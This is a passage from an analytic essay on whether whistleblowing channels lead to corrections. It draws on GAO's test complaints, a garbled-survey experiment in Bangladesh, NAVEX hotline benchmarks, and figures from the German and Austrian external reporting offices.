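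The other disputed case concerned a meat-packing plant in Modesto, California. An anonymous caller left a message saying that children were operating grinders and saws during school hours. Four months later, GAO found no record of the complaint. The department replied that its staff had looked for the company, found only a rented mailbox and no business listing, and judged the complaint not credible. That judgment was correct, because GAO had made the complaint up. But staff had not telephoned the company, and GAO couldn't confirm any of their checks because they hadn't documented them. Even without the two disputed cases, seven of the ten went badly wrong.

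The test also exposed a weakness in official figures. GAO judged only about 5% of a random sample of recorded telephone mediations inadequate, and about 19% of full investigations and other more intensive cases. From these files alone, the division would seem fairly competent, but they left out complaints that staff had never entered, and the region that handled 57% of recorded mediations had a policy of not recording its unsuccessful ones. The test and the file review used different criteria, so the gap between their results is not an exact measure of what the files omitted.

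Ten complaints are too few to estimate a national failure rate. GAO did not choose them at random, and even in a random sample, one success in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Most of the complaints also concerned the caller's own pay rather than danger to others. It is still worrying that an authority which ranked child labour among its top priorities kept no record of the complaint about children and saws.

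The department agreed to all five of GAO's recommendations. On the day of the congressional hearing it announced 250 more investigators, and by August 2013 it had hired or selected about 350, according to GAO. It rewrote its handbook to require staff to record every complaint and every failed mediation, and trained them on this in November 2009. District offices gained access to bankruptcy records, so they no longer had to take an employer's word that he was bankrupt. GAO had also asked Congress to consider suspending the two-year time limit on wage claims while the division investigated, but the two bills that would have done so died in committee. GAO closed its recommendations because of the new rules, tools and staff, and did not mention a second round of test calls in its closing notes.

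### Garbled answers in a garment factory

None of these tests involved a worker with something to fear. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was. The researchers telephoned 2,245 workers to ask about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors during the past year, and randomly assigned them to different versions of the survey.

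One version used "hard garbling", a practical form of the protected reporting that Chassang had earlier modelled with Padró i Miquel. The interviewer told the worker that one in five answers about harassment would automatically be recorded as "yes", whatever the worker said. If a supervisor saw a "yes" beside the worker's name, the worker could truthfully say that the system might have put it there.

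The researchers can remove this noise from the totals, but not from individual records. If *r* is the share of workers who actually answer "yes", the recorded share is *y* = 0.2 + 0.8*r*, so *r* = (*y* − 0.2) / 0.8. Suppose 6.6% of workers report sexual harassment. About 25.3% of the records will then show "yes", and only about 26% of those will come from workers who reported it. Under direct questioning, every recorded "yes" would identify a worker who had reported harassment.

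J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* gives the baseline rates and the increases in percentage points. Adding each increase to its baseline gives the rate under garbling.

| Type of harassment | Direct questions | With garbling | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 14.4% | 4.5 |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.9% | 4.4 |
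| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 6.6% | 4.8 |

In a later version of the paper, Boudreau and colleagues express these as rises of 45%, 290% and 271%. The last two are so large partly because the baselines were very low. Reports of physical harassment, for example, rose from about 15 workers in a thousand to about 59. Even so, ordinary questioning seems to have missed roughly three-quarters of the physical harassment that workers would report when they could deny having reported it.

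The researchers had no independent record of harassment to compare with the answers. Some workers may have misunderstood the procedure, or answered less carefully because they knew the record would be unreliable. Fear of exposure is the likelier explanation for most of the rise, but the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

Reporting did not clearly increase across the different types of harassment when surveys left out the worker's team and supervisor, or when interviewers chatted first to build trust. Companies therefore have reason to doubt that employees will speak up once a form no longer asks for a name. The surveys did not test full anonymity, however, since an interviewer still telephoned each worker.

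The results also show why a supervisor can easily guess who complained. J-PAL reports that production teams averaged seven workers and that 40% of teams had at least one member who had been sexually harassed. The victim was often the only team member to experience harassment, or at least to report it.

Hard garbling can't just be added to a hotline, because it changes some "no" answers to "yes" and people who never call give no answer to change. The company has to ask everyone instead. It also can't discipline a supervisor over a single record that is probably noise. The method is better at showing how widespread a problem is and which teams have the most of it. In Bangladesh, the researchers advised the manufacturer that dismissing every offending manager would be very costly and that changing managers' behaviour might be cheaper. The experiment measured what workers reported, but not whether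 harassment then fell.

An older technique called randomised response leaves the garbling to the respondent, who might roll a die in private and say "yes" whenever it shows a six. A frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no", which distorts the statistics and leaves the workers who do say "yes" more exposed. Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, concluded from experiments that organisations can't systematically rely on this technique, whereas hard garbling improves the answers even after people have learned how it works. Richter (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, reports a substantial improvement over randomised response in simulations, but these can't show whether real employees would trust the method.

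### The ethics and cost of test reports

A false report takes up staff time that could have gone to a real one. This matters most at an overloaded authority. When GAO's investigators tested the Wage and Hour Division, one of its offices had a backlog of 7 to 8 months and another had a backlog of 13 months. During the tests, a staff member drove to an address where there was no employer. A large company is less affected. If each of Soltes's inquiries took two hours of staff time, an invented figure, all four would take up one working day at a company. The company that hired a forensics expert spent a good deal more.

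The tests also deceived people. Soltes's university decided that his study was not research on human subjects, because he was writing to firms. That was a lenient judgment, since a person at each firm had to open the message and may have started wondering which colleague had carried the swastika. Soltes limited the harm by naming no suspect, and he agreed not to publish the companies' names. As a result, employees could not learn from his paper whether their own hotline was broken.

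GAO named the agency, published clips of the calls and referred the false claim about tax records to the department's inspector general. A public authority should expect more scrutiny than a private company, and GAO's findings led to changes that an anonymous study might not have achieved. But a test of an organisation can easily become a trap for a junior employee, particularly when the underlying problem is understaffing.

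Precautions also make a test less realistic. Soltes's vague questions did little damage because they gave companies little to investigate. A detailed accusation against a real plant manager would show much more about how the company handles serious reports, but it could ruin an innocent manager's reputation. As a compromise, the board could approve a test without telling the staff who handle reports. A manager who has agreed to it could play the accused, and the tester could end the exercise as soon as someone opens an investigation. That protects the manager and saves money, but it leaves the investigation untested.

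Regular testing also carries the risk that staff who know some reports are fake will dismiss a strange but genuine one as a test, as the Modesto complaint illustrates. The safest rule is to record every report and treat it as real until the tester says otherwise. Under that rule, the Modesto staff would have logged the call about the children, noted that the address was a mailbox, and telephoned the company before deciding it did not exist.

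## What companies' own hotline records show

Test reports rarely reach an investigation. Companies' own records show how real cases ended, but only as the companies describe them. Outsiders seldom see these records, and much of what researchers know about them comes from one American company, NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for managing reports.

### Nearly two million reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. One of their questions was whether companies had set up hotlines only "on paper" to satisfy the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. NAVEX gave them data on each report, including its subject, whether managers allegedly knew of the problem or took part in it, how often management opened the file, and how the review ended. They could not read what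 the reporter had written, so they could not judge how serious a report was or whether the company had filed it under the right subject.

Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, and workplace safety made up 8.1%. Accounting, the subject for which Congress had originally required hotlines, made up 0.7%, and its share fell after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered money to people who reported to the authorities. Some of the most valuable accounting reports may have gone to the authorities instead.

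Stubben and Welch treated a hotline as actively used if it received more reports, if the reports contained more information, and if management looked at them more often. How often managers open reports is a useful check for decoupling, because a company that keeps a hotline for show has little reason to read them. The check is imperfect, since a manager may open a report to prepare a legal defence or to work out who wrote it.

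### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports had fewer and smaller government fines. They also had fewer material lawsuits, meaning those big enough to matter to investors, and those lawsuits cost them less. This is consistent with reports letting managers fix problems early. If reports mainly reflected wrongdoing, companies with more of them should later have faced more lawsuits and fines.

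The commonly cited effect sizes come from a 2018 draft. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year, and 8.9% less in settlements, for each increase of one standard deviation in hotline use. A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ. If hotline use followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average would use its hotline more than about 84% of other companies do. For a company that would otherwise have 20 pending lawsuits and pay $10 million in settlements, the difference would be about 0.8 lawsuits and $890,000.

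Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives slightly different figures, 3.8% and 9.1%, and adds that the association was stronger over three years. An article on the legal publishing site JD Supra, based on an interview with Welch, gives three-year differences of 6.9% fewer material lawsuits and almost 20% less in settlements. A second JD Supra article lists fewer reports to regulators among the draft's findings. The published paper's abstract mentions only fines and lawsuits, so the finding on reports to regulators deserves less weight.

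Busier hotlines may go with fewer lawsuits only because better-run companies tend to have both. The draft's results make this plausible. Companies that used their hotlines more were older and more profitable. Among companies in the S&P 1500 share index, those with weaker governance used their hotlines less, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary.

Companies with busy hotlines could face fewer lawsuits than those with quiet ones even if no hotline ever prevented a lawsuit. Suppose 100 well-run companies have five lawsuits each and 100 badly run ones have ten. If 80 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones have busy hotlines, the companies with busy hotlines will average six lawsuits and those with quiet hotlines will average nine.

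Stubben and Welch addressed this with regressions, which compare companies after allowing for measured differences between them. Company accounts show age and profits but not a chief executive's willingness to hear bad news, so the regressions can't adjust for that willingness. The association was about 4% in the first year, small enough that a modest unmeasured difference could produce it. The order of events helps a little, since later lawsuits can't have prompted earlier reports, but good management also comes before the lawsuits and could still explain the association.

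Welch himself said, in remarks published by the law firm Constantine Cannon, that companies with more internal reports "are soliciting more". That may be the whole explanation, since managers who ask for reports probably look for problems in other ways too. The 2018 summary left open whether companies that manage earnings, meaning they adjust their accounts to make profits look better, neglect their hotlines, or whether hotlines help prevent the practice. To separate these explanations, researchers would need companies that started promoting their hotlines for reasons unrelated to the quality of their management.

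Even if the hotlines did reduce lawsuits, they could have done so simply by reassuring employees who would otherwise have sued or written to a regulator. Fewer external reports would then be a sign that the hotline had kept the matter inside the company. Fines are better evidence, because an inspector can find a violation that no employee mentioned. But fines miss violations that nobody outside the company discovers, and injury or recall figures would be a better measure of danger than lawsuits or fines.

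NAVEX, which supplied the data, had an interest in the result. Fox disclosed in *Advantages of a Whistleblower Reporting System* that NAVEX also sponsored the podcast series in which he interviewed Welch about the draft. A leading accounting journal still accepted the findings after review, but other researchers need NAVEX's cooperation to check them.

### The 2026 benchmark

NAVEX also publishes its own statistics every year. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees in total. For most measures, NAVEX calculates a figure for each organisation and takes the median, so that a few very large employers don't dominate the results.

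| Measure | Median organisation | Middle 80% of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.3 to 13.6 |
| Allegations substantiated | 44% | 8% to 83% |
| Days to close a case | 28 | 9 to 88 |

Workplace conduct, which is mostly personnel matters, made up 47.8% of all reports. Business integrity made up 34.5%. This broad category includes bribery, data privacy and, because NAVEX has many health care customers, patient care. Environment, health and safety accounted for 7.2%, misuse of company assets for 3.8% and accounting for 2.3%. The remaining 4.4% did not fit any of these categories.

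These organisations are all NAVEX customers with at least ten reports in the year, so they are not a random sample (Morrison, 2026, *Benchmarking*). An employer that pays for a hotline and a case management system probably takes reports more seriously than one that puts an email address on a poster. About 82% of the reports came from North America.

The ten-report minimum also removes the quietest hotlines, which a sceptic would most want to see, and distorts the figures for small employers. A company with 200 workers is included only if it receives at least five reports per 100 employees, about three times the overall median. This probably helps explain why organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees have a median of 3.27 reports per 100 employees.

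NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Vorfallmanagement Benchmark Executive Summary und regionale Daten-Highlights 2026* (2026) gives 0.77 reports per 100 employees for Europe, less than half the worldwide median. European organisations substantiated 44% of reports, the same as elsewhere, but took a median of 51 days to close a case. That is still well within the three months the Directive allows for feedback.

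### What the number of reports leaves out

NAVEX describes the 1.65 as a record and treats rising volume as broadly encouraging, since people who trust a hotline are more likely to use it. But the figure depends heavily on what an organisation counts. The median is 1.06 reports per 100 employees at organisations that log only telephone and web reports, and 2.36 at those that also log emails, letters and conversations with managers. A company could probably double its volume by logging these other reports, even if no more employees spoke up.

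Companies can just as easily make the number of reports fall. Stubben and Welch wrote in an article for NAVEX Global (2018) that many executive teams told their compliance officers the goal was zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees about the hotline, or by making them uncomfortable using it. They also cited a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

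What the reports are about matters more than how many there are. At the median rate, a plant with 1,000 workers would receive 16 or 17 reports a year. If their subjects followed the overall mix, about one a year would concern health and safety. A report about product quality or safety, the category that best fits our meat packer's old meat, would arrive about once every nine years. This estimate is rough, and a food manufacturer presumably gets more reports about its products than a bank does. Still, the plant could receive twice as many reports and learn nothing about the meat. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo were using its ethics hotline while branches opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

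Among NAVEX's customers, those with the fewest reports per employee had a much larger share of reports about accounting, and a much smaller share about workplace conduct, than the others. NAVEX suggests that these organisations may explain the purpose of the hotline differently. An employer that tells staff to use it only for fraud will receive fewer reports per employee than one that invites every grievance, but it may still hear about more of its frauds.

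### Why the substantiation rate misleads

NAVEX calculates the substantiation rate by dividing substantiated reports by all reports on which companies reached a finding. It calls a high rate a generally positive sign, because it suggests that employees send good reports and that investigators do their job. The overall rate mixes very different kinds of report, as an invented comparison of two plants shows. Each plant has reached a finding on 100 reports.

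| | Findings at each plant | Substantiated at Plant A | Substantiated at Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel and other matters | 92 | 45 | 37 |
| Safety | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 45 |

Both plants have an overall rate of 45%, even though Plant B confirmed every safety report and Plant A confirmed none. A director who sees only the overall rate can't tell them apart, because personnel complaints are so numerous that they almost entirely determine it.

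The calculation leaves out reports that a company closes for "insufficient information." If Plant A moves 20 of its 55 rejected reports into that category, its confirmation rate rises from 45% to 56%, although it hasn't confirmed any more reports. Some reports are too vague to investigate, but an investigator who asks no questions will also end up with insufficient information.

Plant A is not typical of NAVEX's customers, who substantiated safety reports more often than most others.

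| Type of report | Share of all reports | Substantiated | Median days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.43% | 83% | 16 |
| Misuse or theft of assets | 3.78% | 74% | 30 |
| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 69% | 36 |
| Health and safety | 6.60% | 64% | 23 |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.28% | 46% | 40 |
| Harassment | 4.62% | 45% | 30 |
| Bribery and corruption | 0.45% | 40% | 68 |
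| Discrimination | 5.59% | 32% | 32 |
| Retaliation | 1.20% | 16% | 35 |

These figures are the strongest evidence here for the warning hypothesis. The small shares amount to about 156,000 health and safety reports and 16,000 product reports in one year. Companies confirmed around two-thirds of the reports on which they reached a finding. If hotlines only reassured, companies would have little reason to admit so often that the reporter was right. The figures don't show how dangerous the confirmed problems were, since the health and safety category covers everything from a faulty machine to the locks on a building.

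The accused company still decides whether a report is substantiated, and the table shows some signs that this affects the results. Companies confirmed 74% of reports of misused assets, where the company is usually the victim, but only 16% of reports of retaliation, where a confirmed report can help an employee sue. Self-interest would produce this pattern, but it doesn't explain the high confirmation rates for reports of unsafe products and workplaces, which can also cost a company a lot of money.

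Ease of proof fits the whole table somewhat better. Investigators can count missing stock or look at a blocked fire exit, but to prove retaliation or discrimination they have to show what a manager was thinking. Both explanations may be true, and the hotline records alone can't show how much each contributes.

According to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, organisations in Europe substantiated 32% of retaliation reports, compared with 17% in North America. The article attributes the gap to differences in investigative rigour and in what people regard as retaliation. If that is right, a low rate may depend as much on who investigates and by what standard as on the merit of the reports.

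The same difficulty affects anonymous reports. In NAVEX's 2026 data, companies substantiated half of the reports from people who gave their names and about a third of the anonymous ones. Anonymous reports are harder to check, and only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing. But experienced audit committee members also trusted anonymous claims less in the experiment from the previous section, so some of the gap may come from investigators giving up sooner. The substantiation rate was highest, at 60%, for reports made through routes other than the telephone and the web, mostly in person, compared with 33% for telephone reports.

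NAVEX's benchmark also counts each report under a single main subject. NAVEX asks customers to put the most serious matter first, but the customer decides which one that is. If a company relabels the packer's report as a quarrel with her supervisor, as Edelman's theory predicts, it can confirm the quarrel and record the report as substantiated without anyone inspecting the meat.

### What companies do after confirming a report

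NAVEX's customers took no action on 13.7% of the reports they substantiated, the lowest share in five years. They took no action on 22.4% of substantiated reports about environment, health and safety, more than twice the share for workplace conduct. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees took no action on 35.9% of substantiated reports across all subjects.

Some of these cases may be harmless. For example, a mechanic may have replaced a broken machine guard before the investigator arrived, leaving nothing more to do. But the share at small employers, more than a third, is more worrying, especially since these employers care enough to pay for a hotline.

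Even where the company acted, the records show little about the danger. NAVEX sorts outcomes into discipline, dismissal or other departure, training, policy change, referral, no action and "other". Most of these describe what happened to a person, and none is specifically for removing a hazard. If the meat plant dismisses the supervisor who changed the dates, it can record a firm response while the packs are still on the shelves.

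The closing date is also a poor guide to when a company solved a problem. Depending on the subject, companies closed between 15% and 25% of cases within 24 hours. NAVEX warns that in many of these cases, the person running the hotline passed the case to another department and marked it closed while that department was still investigating. The median of 28 days can therefore understate how long people wait for an answer, and a repair may take longer still.

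That median rose from 21 days a year earlier. NAVEX reads the rise, together with the higher volume of reports and the drop in "no action" outcomes, as a sign of "greater procedural rigor". It concedes that its data can't identify the cause, and mentions staff cuts and AI tools that add a step of human checking. The median would also rise if investigators had too many cases.

In NAVEX's benchmark, the median gap between an incident and the report was eight days overall, five for environment, health and safety, and fifteen for accounting. Employees who report a safety problem therefore usually do so within a week, which often leaves time to act. The figures cover only incidents that someone reported, so a worker who has kept quiet about a faulty machine for three years doesn't affect the median. The benchmark also lacks the later dates needed to calculate lead time.

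## What national authorities' records show under the EU Directive

A public authority usually has less to lose by finding that a report is right than a company judging a report about itself, so the authority's records should be better evidence of whether reports lead to corrections. But an authority often passes a report to another body and never learns how the case ended. Germany's federal reporting office has this problem, although a researcher has followed its reports further than the office does in its annual statistics.

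### The German office and the reports it receives

Germany's federal external reporting office, the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, opened on 2 July 2023. It belongs to the Federal Office of Justice but works independently of it. People can report companies and public bodies anywhere in the country, although two specialist authorities deal with financial markets and competition law.

Germany's federal external reporting office, the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, received 410 reports in its first six months, according to its *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). Its *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025) lists 1,802 for 2024 and more than 1,400 for the first half of 2025. In *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes* (2025), Kölbel, a professor at LMU Munich, followed the 2,212 reports from 2023 and 2024 up to the end of February 2025. He also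 analysed a sample of 272 reports, taking every seventh one in order of arrival, and interviewed seven staff members.

His study is independent, but he had to rely on the office for his data. Confidentiality rules meant that the office's own staff had to fill in the questionnaires on the sampled reports, and the interviewees did not let him quote them.

About 61% of the people who filed reports were current or former employees of the organisation they reported. Another 20% had no work connection to the matter and wrote about things they had seen online or in their neighbourhood. German law doesn't cover such reports, so the office can't pursue them.

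The largest specific subject was workers' health, safety and conditions, with 418 reports. Data protection followed with 92, the environment with 34 and public health with 25. A further 786 reports fell under "other breaches", mostly suspected crimes such as tax offences and embezzlement. Kölbel lists every legal field with at least ten recorded reports, and food safety is not among them.

Few of the reports concerned a grave public danger. Staff rated only 13 of the 272 sampled reports as highly important beyond the reporter's own situation, which suggests roughly 100 among all 2,212. They told Kölbel that nobody had yet reported a serious crime and that the more important cases often concerned repeated breaches of working-time or data protection rules. The office's record therefore shows a good deal about how it handles ordinary violations but very little about how it would handle a looming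 disaster.

The people who came to the office had rarely tried their employer's internal channel first. In the sample, the office's staff knew of only six who had, compared with 41 who had told a manager. The true numbers are probably higher, because in two-thirds of cases the staff didn't know what the person had done earlier. Lawmakers had hoped the office's advisers would steer people towards internal channels, but callers seldom wanted that. Some distrusted their employer's channel or had already had a bad experience with it, and others worked for firms too small to have one.

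### An office that sorts reports but doesn't investigate them

The office may ask the employer, third parties or other authorities for information to help it judge whether a report is plausible, but it rarely does. Among the 1,180 reports for which it had recorded some follow-up, it had demanded information from the employer five times and never from third parties or other authorities. In about a tenth of the sampled cases, staff did research online, using a separate computer so that website owners couldn't trace the visit to the federal government.

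The office leaves real investigation to prosecutors and specialist authorities, as the law intends. It decides whether the law covers a report and whether the report has enough substance to pass on. The law doesn't define substance, so staff wrote a working definition, which requires a report to give the responsible authority enough leads to investigate. They admitted that applying it takes experience and some gut feeling. They are more generous with serious allegations and stricter when they expect the receiving authority to be demanding.

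This is some evidence for the warning hypothesis, because the office responds to a report's content. But the office can complete only the third of the six steps between a problem and its correction (getting the report to the right people) and part of the fourth (assessing it). Someone else has to investigate and correct the problem, and may not share the office's view of the case.

The office usually meets the Directive's deadlines. Of the 1,160 reporters who wanted an acknowledgement and could receive one, 94% got it within seven days. The office missed the deadline for feedback in 103 cases, or 4.7% of all reports. That share would be somewhat higher if the total excluded reports from people who left no way to reach them and cases where feedback was not yet due.

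Because of their workload, however, handlers often skim a report in the first few days and read it closely only when the three months are nearly up. In the 83 sampled cases with usable dates, the office took a median of 13 weeks to close a report or pass it on. Staff prioritise urgent cases, including those involving a danger to life or health, and the packer's report might well qualify. If nobody spotted the urgency, the food inspectors might not receive her report until long after customers had eaten the meat.

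The delay is partly due to staffing. At the start of 2025 the office had seven case handlers, some part-time, and fewer staff overall than lawmakers had planned. The 1,802 reports from 2024 come to about 260 per handler. The handlers also answered 814 requests for advice that year, and more than 1,000 in the first half of 2025.

### Why most reports ended at the office

By the end of February 2025 the office had recorded a decision on 1,159 of the 2,212 reports. It had closed 807 of them without passing them on. This sounds like a very poor result, but Kölbel's breakdown of the reasons makes it look more reasonable. Staff had entered a specific reason for 718 closures:

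| Reason for closing the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| The law did not cover the reporter, the subject or both | 543 |
| The report had too little substance | 122 |
| The reporter withdrew it | 46 |
| Other specific reasons | 7 |

The office closed only one report on the grounds that the breach was minor, so it has hardly used a rule that could make it easy to dismiss awkward reports. Trivial complaints were usually rejected earlier, because the law didn't cover them or they contained too little to investigate.

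The share of reports the office passed on depends heavily on which reports are counted. It passed on 342, or 15% of everything it received. But nearly half of the reports were still waiting for a recorded decision, and the office had no power to act on the 543 that fell outside the law. Excluding both groups, it passed on more than half.

The office also had to close some well-founded reports because no authority could act on them. Certain breaches of consumer and competition law, for example, carry no public penalty, and the injured party has to sue. Staff found these cases frustrating and opposed widening the law to cover more conduct that is harmful but legal, since they would have to accept reports about it and then close them all.

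### What became of the reports it passed on

The office sent 108 reports to prosecutors and 190 to other authorities, such as labour inspectorates and environmental agencies. It took up another 44 with the employer. Kölbel recorded what prosecutors and authorities had told the office by the cut-off date.

| | Prosecutors | Other authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Reports passed on | 108 | 190 |
| Investigation opened | 48 | 67 |
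| Investigation declined | 19 | 13 |
| Office doesn't know | 41 | 110 |
| **Investigations known to have ended** | **25** | **25** |
| Ended for lack of evidence | 22 | 5 |
| Ended for other reasons | 2 | 13 |
| Charges or penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Some other result | 1 | 6 |

The office knew of no criminal charges and one penalty resulting from the 2,212 reports. Kölbel adds that authorities somewhat more often took regulatory measures, such as imposing new requirements on an organisation. These measures probably account for most of the six "other results".

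These early results probably make the office look less effective than it is. A prosecutor can drop a weak case in a month, while a strong one may take years, so the first investigations to end are disproportionately weak. The sample is also small. If one investigation in ten led to charges, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing none among the first 25.

But the results may not improve much with time. The reports from the second half of 2023 had been with the office for at least 14 months by the cut-off date. It had sent 41 of them to prosecutors, who opened 26 investigations. Sixteen of these had ended, all without charges. Staff told Kölbel they were surprised that prosecutors had done so little with the cases, but couldn't explain why.

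The results from other authorities are harder to interpret, because so many are missing. Seven of the 25 completed investigations led to a penalty or some other result. Another 152 cases were still open or had gone to authorities that hadn't told the office what they did. Secrecy rules often bar tax authorities, for example, from telling the office anything, however useful the report was. If the 152 cases ended in the same proportions as the completed ones, about 50 of the 190 reports would eventually have some effect. The actual number could be from 7 to 159.

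The categories also leave out whether the danger was removed, which matters most to someone exposed to it. An inspector may have a factory's blocked fire exit cleared and close the case without a penalty. The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes writes that authorities visited sites after receiving its letters on workplace safety, the environment, fire protection and food hygiene, and that organisations corrected breaches. This is the most direct evidence that reports to the office have removed dangers, but the office doesn't say how many visits or corrections there were, or describe any single case. Kölbel couldn't work out from the data how often authorities had confirmed a report or remedied the breach.

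Results were clearer when the office contacted employers directly. It did so most often because an employer had no internal channel, or had one that breached confidentiality or led to punishment for people who reported. Employers almost always did what the office asked, so one of its best-documented achievements so far is getting more employers to set up reporting channels.

Kölbel concludes that the office has contributed only modestly to law enforcement but gives valuable help to people who don't know where to turn. He attributes the modest results to the kind of reports that come in and the limits of the law, not to the staff. That assessment seems fair, but the staff say many people who file reports expect the office to investigate and are disappointed. Its reassuring name and federal status may lead people to overestimate what it can do for them.

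Nobody knows how many of these problems would have come to light without the office. Germans could already report to the police, prosecutors and specialist regulators, and they still can. But the office saves them from finding the right one. Reporting to it also gives them statutory protection against retaliation, which reporting directly to the police doesn't.

### When confidentiality stops a report

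The office can also close a report to protect the person who made it. Kölbel found that concern for confidentiality was the main reason for closing reports that the law covered and that had enough substance to pass on.

The details of a report often identify its author even if the office removes the name. Prosecutors can also compel the office to reveal a name it knows. The name then goes into a case file that the accused company's lawyers may be able to read.

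The office explains this to reporters and discusses with them what it may pass on. If a reporter refuses to take the risk or doesn't answer, the office weighs the danger to them against the importance of the matter. It then passes the report on only if the problem is also serious for others, or if the law requires it to notify the authorities, as with certain grave crimes.

Prosecutors don't much like these disguised reports, because many expect to be able to question the reporter or call them as a witness. The office must also protect the identities of other people in the report, so its letters may give a prosecutor very little to start from. The office has started naming the organisation where it believes the law allows this, because an authority may otherwise be unable to tell whether it has jurisdiction.

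A stricter confidentiality rule might therefore bring in more reports but make each one less useful. Kölbel suggests discussing the opposite problem, whether the exceptions that let prosecutors obtain names deter people from reporting. If people trusted that their names would stay secret, more of them might agree to let the office pass their reports on. The office's statistics don't show how many sound reports it has closed because it lacked this agreement, although that number would help lawmakers decide.

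### How counting rules change the picture

The first annual report of the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes made the office look less active than it later proved to be. The office reported that, from 410 reports, it had sent 22 cases to prosecutors and 16 to other authorities by the end of 2023. Kölbel followed the same reports to February 2025, by which time those figures had risen to 41 and 48. Known criminal investigations had risen from 9 to 26.

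The difference arises because an annual report counts what happened within the year, whereas Kölbel grouped reports by the date they arrived and then waited for their outcomes. The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes counts 71 cases sent to prosecutors in 2024 and 33 investigations opened, but some of these began as reports in 2023. Dividing one year's referrals by the same year's reports would give a misleading success rate, particularly while the number of reports is rising fast. An authority could avoid this by updating the results of earlier reports each year.

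Even the number of reports depends on what the office decides to count. Since October 2024, it has treated messages that obviously fall outside the law as requests for advice rather than reports. Recorded advice cases rose from an average of 50 a month to 124, and the number of reports is lower than it would have been under the old rule. This change alone would raise the office's success rate even if the number of corrections stayed the same.

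### Austria counts reports but not results

Austria's reporting office belongs to the Federal Bureau of Anti-Corruption, a part of the interior ministry. In March 2026 opposition members of parliament sent the interior minister 61 questions about it. The minister's reply (Karner, 2026) lists 46 reports for the last four months of 2023, 101 for 2024 and 120 for 2025. About three-quarters of all the reports, including those from early 2026, were anonymous.

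The bureau keeps no statistics on how many of these reports were well founded, how many it dropped or forwarded, or how many led to disciplinary proceedings. Karner explained that the law doesn't require it to count reports it finds unfounded or doesn't pursue. He wrote that the bureau can't collect data on criminal investigations, court cases and financial damage because of data protection rules and because courts and other authorities have no duty to report back.

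The totals are hard to compare with other figures because the bureau combines reports from two channels, an external one for the whole country and an internal one for the ministry's own staff. It also counts every message on arrival, whether or not the law covers it, and lets reporters choose the subject. Of the 120 reports in 2025, 56 were about corruption or abuse of office, as one would expect at an anti-corruption bureau. Only seven reports since the office opened concerned food safety or animal health.

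Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that organisations will avoid collecting data on results, and Austria fits that prediction. The minister's explanation is also plausible, since a small office can't force a court to answer its letters. But data protection is a weak reason for not having a total, because an authority could return a one-word result, such as "confirmed" or "corrected", without naming anyone. Parliament would have to require this, and so far it hasn't. Until it does, neither the bureau nor its critics can show whether it works.

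### What other authorities can do

Germany and Austria use only two of the many models for these authorities. In December 2024, the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA), which includes the German office, sent its 32 members a questionnaire, and 28 replied. NEIWA's *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025) found that 57% of respondents could both receive reports and investigate the wrongdoing they described. Another 14% could only receive reports, and 29% had other roles, such as giving advice or forwarding reports.

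The 57% figure is less reliable than it looks. It should represent 16 authorities, but the survey names only 15, and it also lists one of them, the Romanian Ministry of Justice, under "only receive". In a later part of the same survey, 71% of members said they had investigative powers such as requesting information or interviewing witnesses. The German office's reply illustrates why such answers vary, as it told the network that whether it investigates depends on the definition. The percentages also count authorities rather than countries. Belgium and Spain each have several, and some are from Georgia and Montenegro, which are outside the EU.

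The table compares some of the members that described their powers and how they deal with anonymous reports.

| Authority | Role | Anonymous share of reports | Tool for writing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, federal reporting office | Checks reports and passes them on | 61–80% | Yes |
| Ireland, Protected Disclosures Commissioner | Finds the right recipient and passes reports on | Under 20% | Partial |
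| Ireland, police ombudsman (Fiosrú) | Receives and investigates | Under 20% | Yes |
| Italy, National Anticorruption Authority | Receives and investigates | 41–60% | Partial |
| France, Defender of Rights | Receives and investigates | Under 20% | Partial |
| Greece, National Transparency Authority | Receives and investigates | Over 80% | Yes |
| Sweden, Work Environment Authority | Receives and investigates | Over 80% | No |

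"Partial" covers makeshift solutions, such as an anonymous email address or a go-between. Latvia doesn't appear in the table because its law doesn't allow anonymous reports. People can report anonymously to the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority only through a lawyer or another trusted person, and fewer than 20% of the reports it receives are anonymous.

An authority that can investigate reports itself doesn't have to hand them over to another body, the step after which German reports often can't be tracked. A labour inspectorate that receives a report about an unguarded machine, for example, can send its own inspector. But it may not do so. The American Wage and Hour Division failed even to record half of the test complaints it received. The survey covers only powers and procedures, so it doesn't show which of these authorities corrects more problems.

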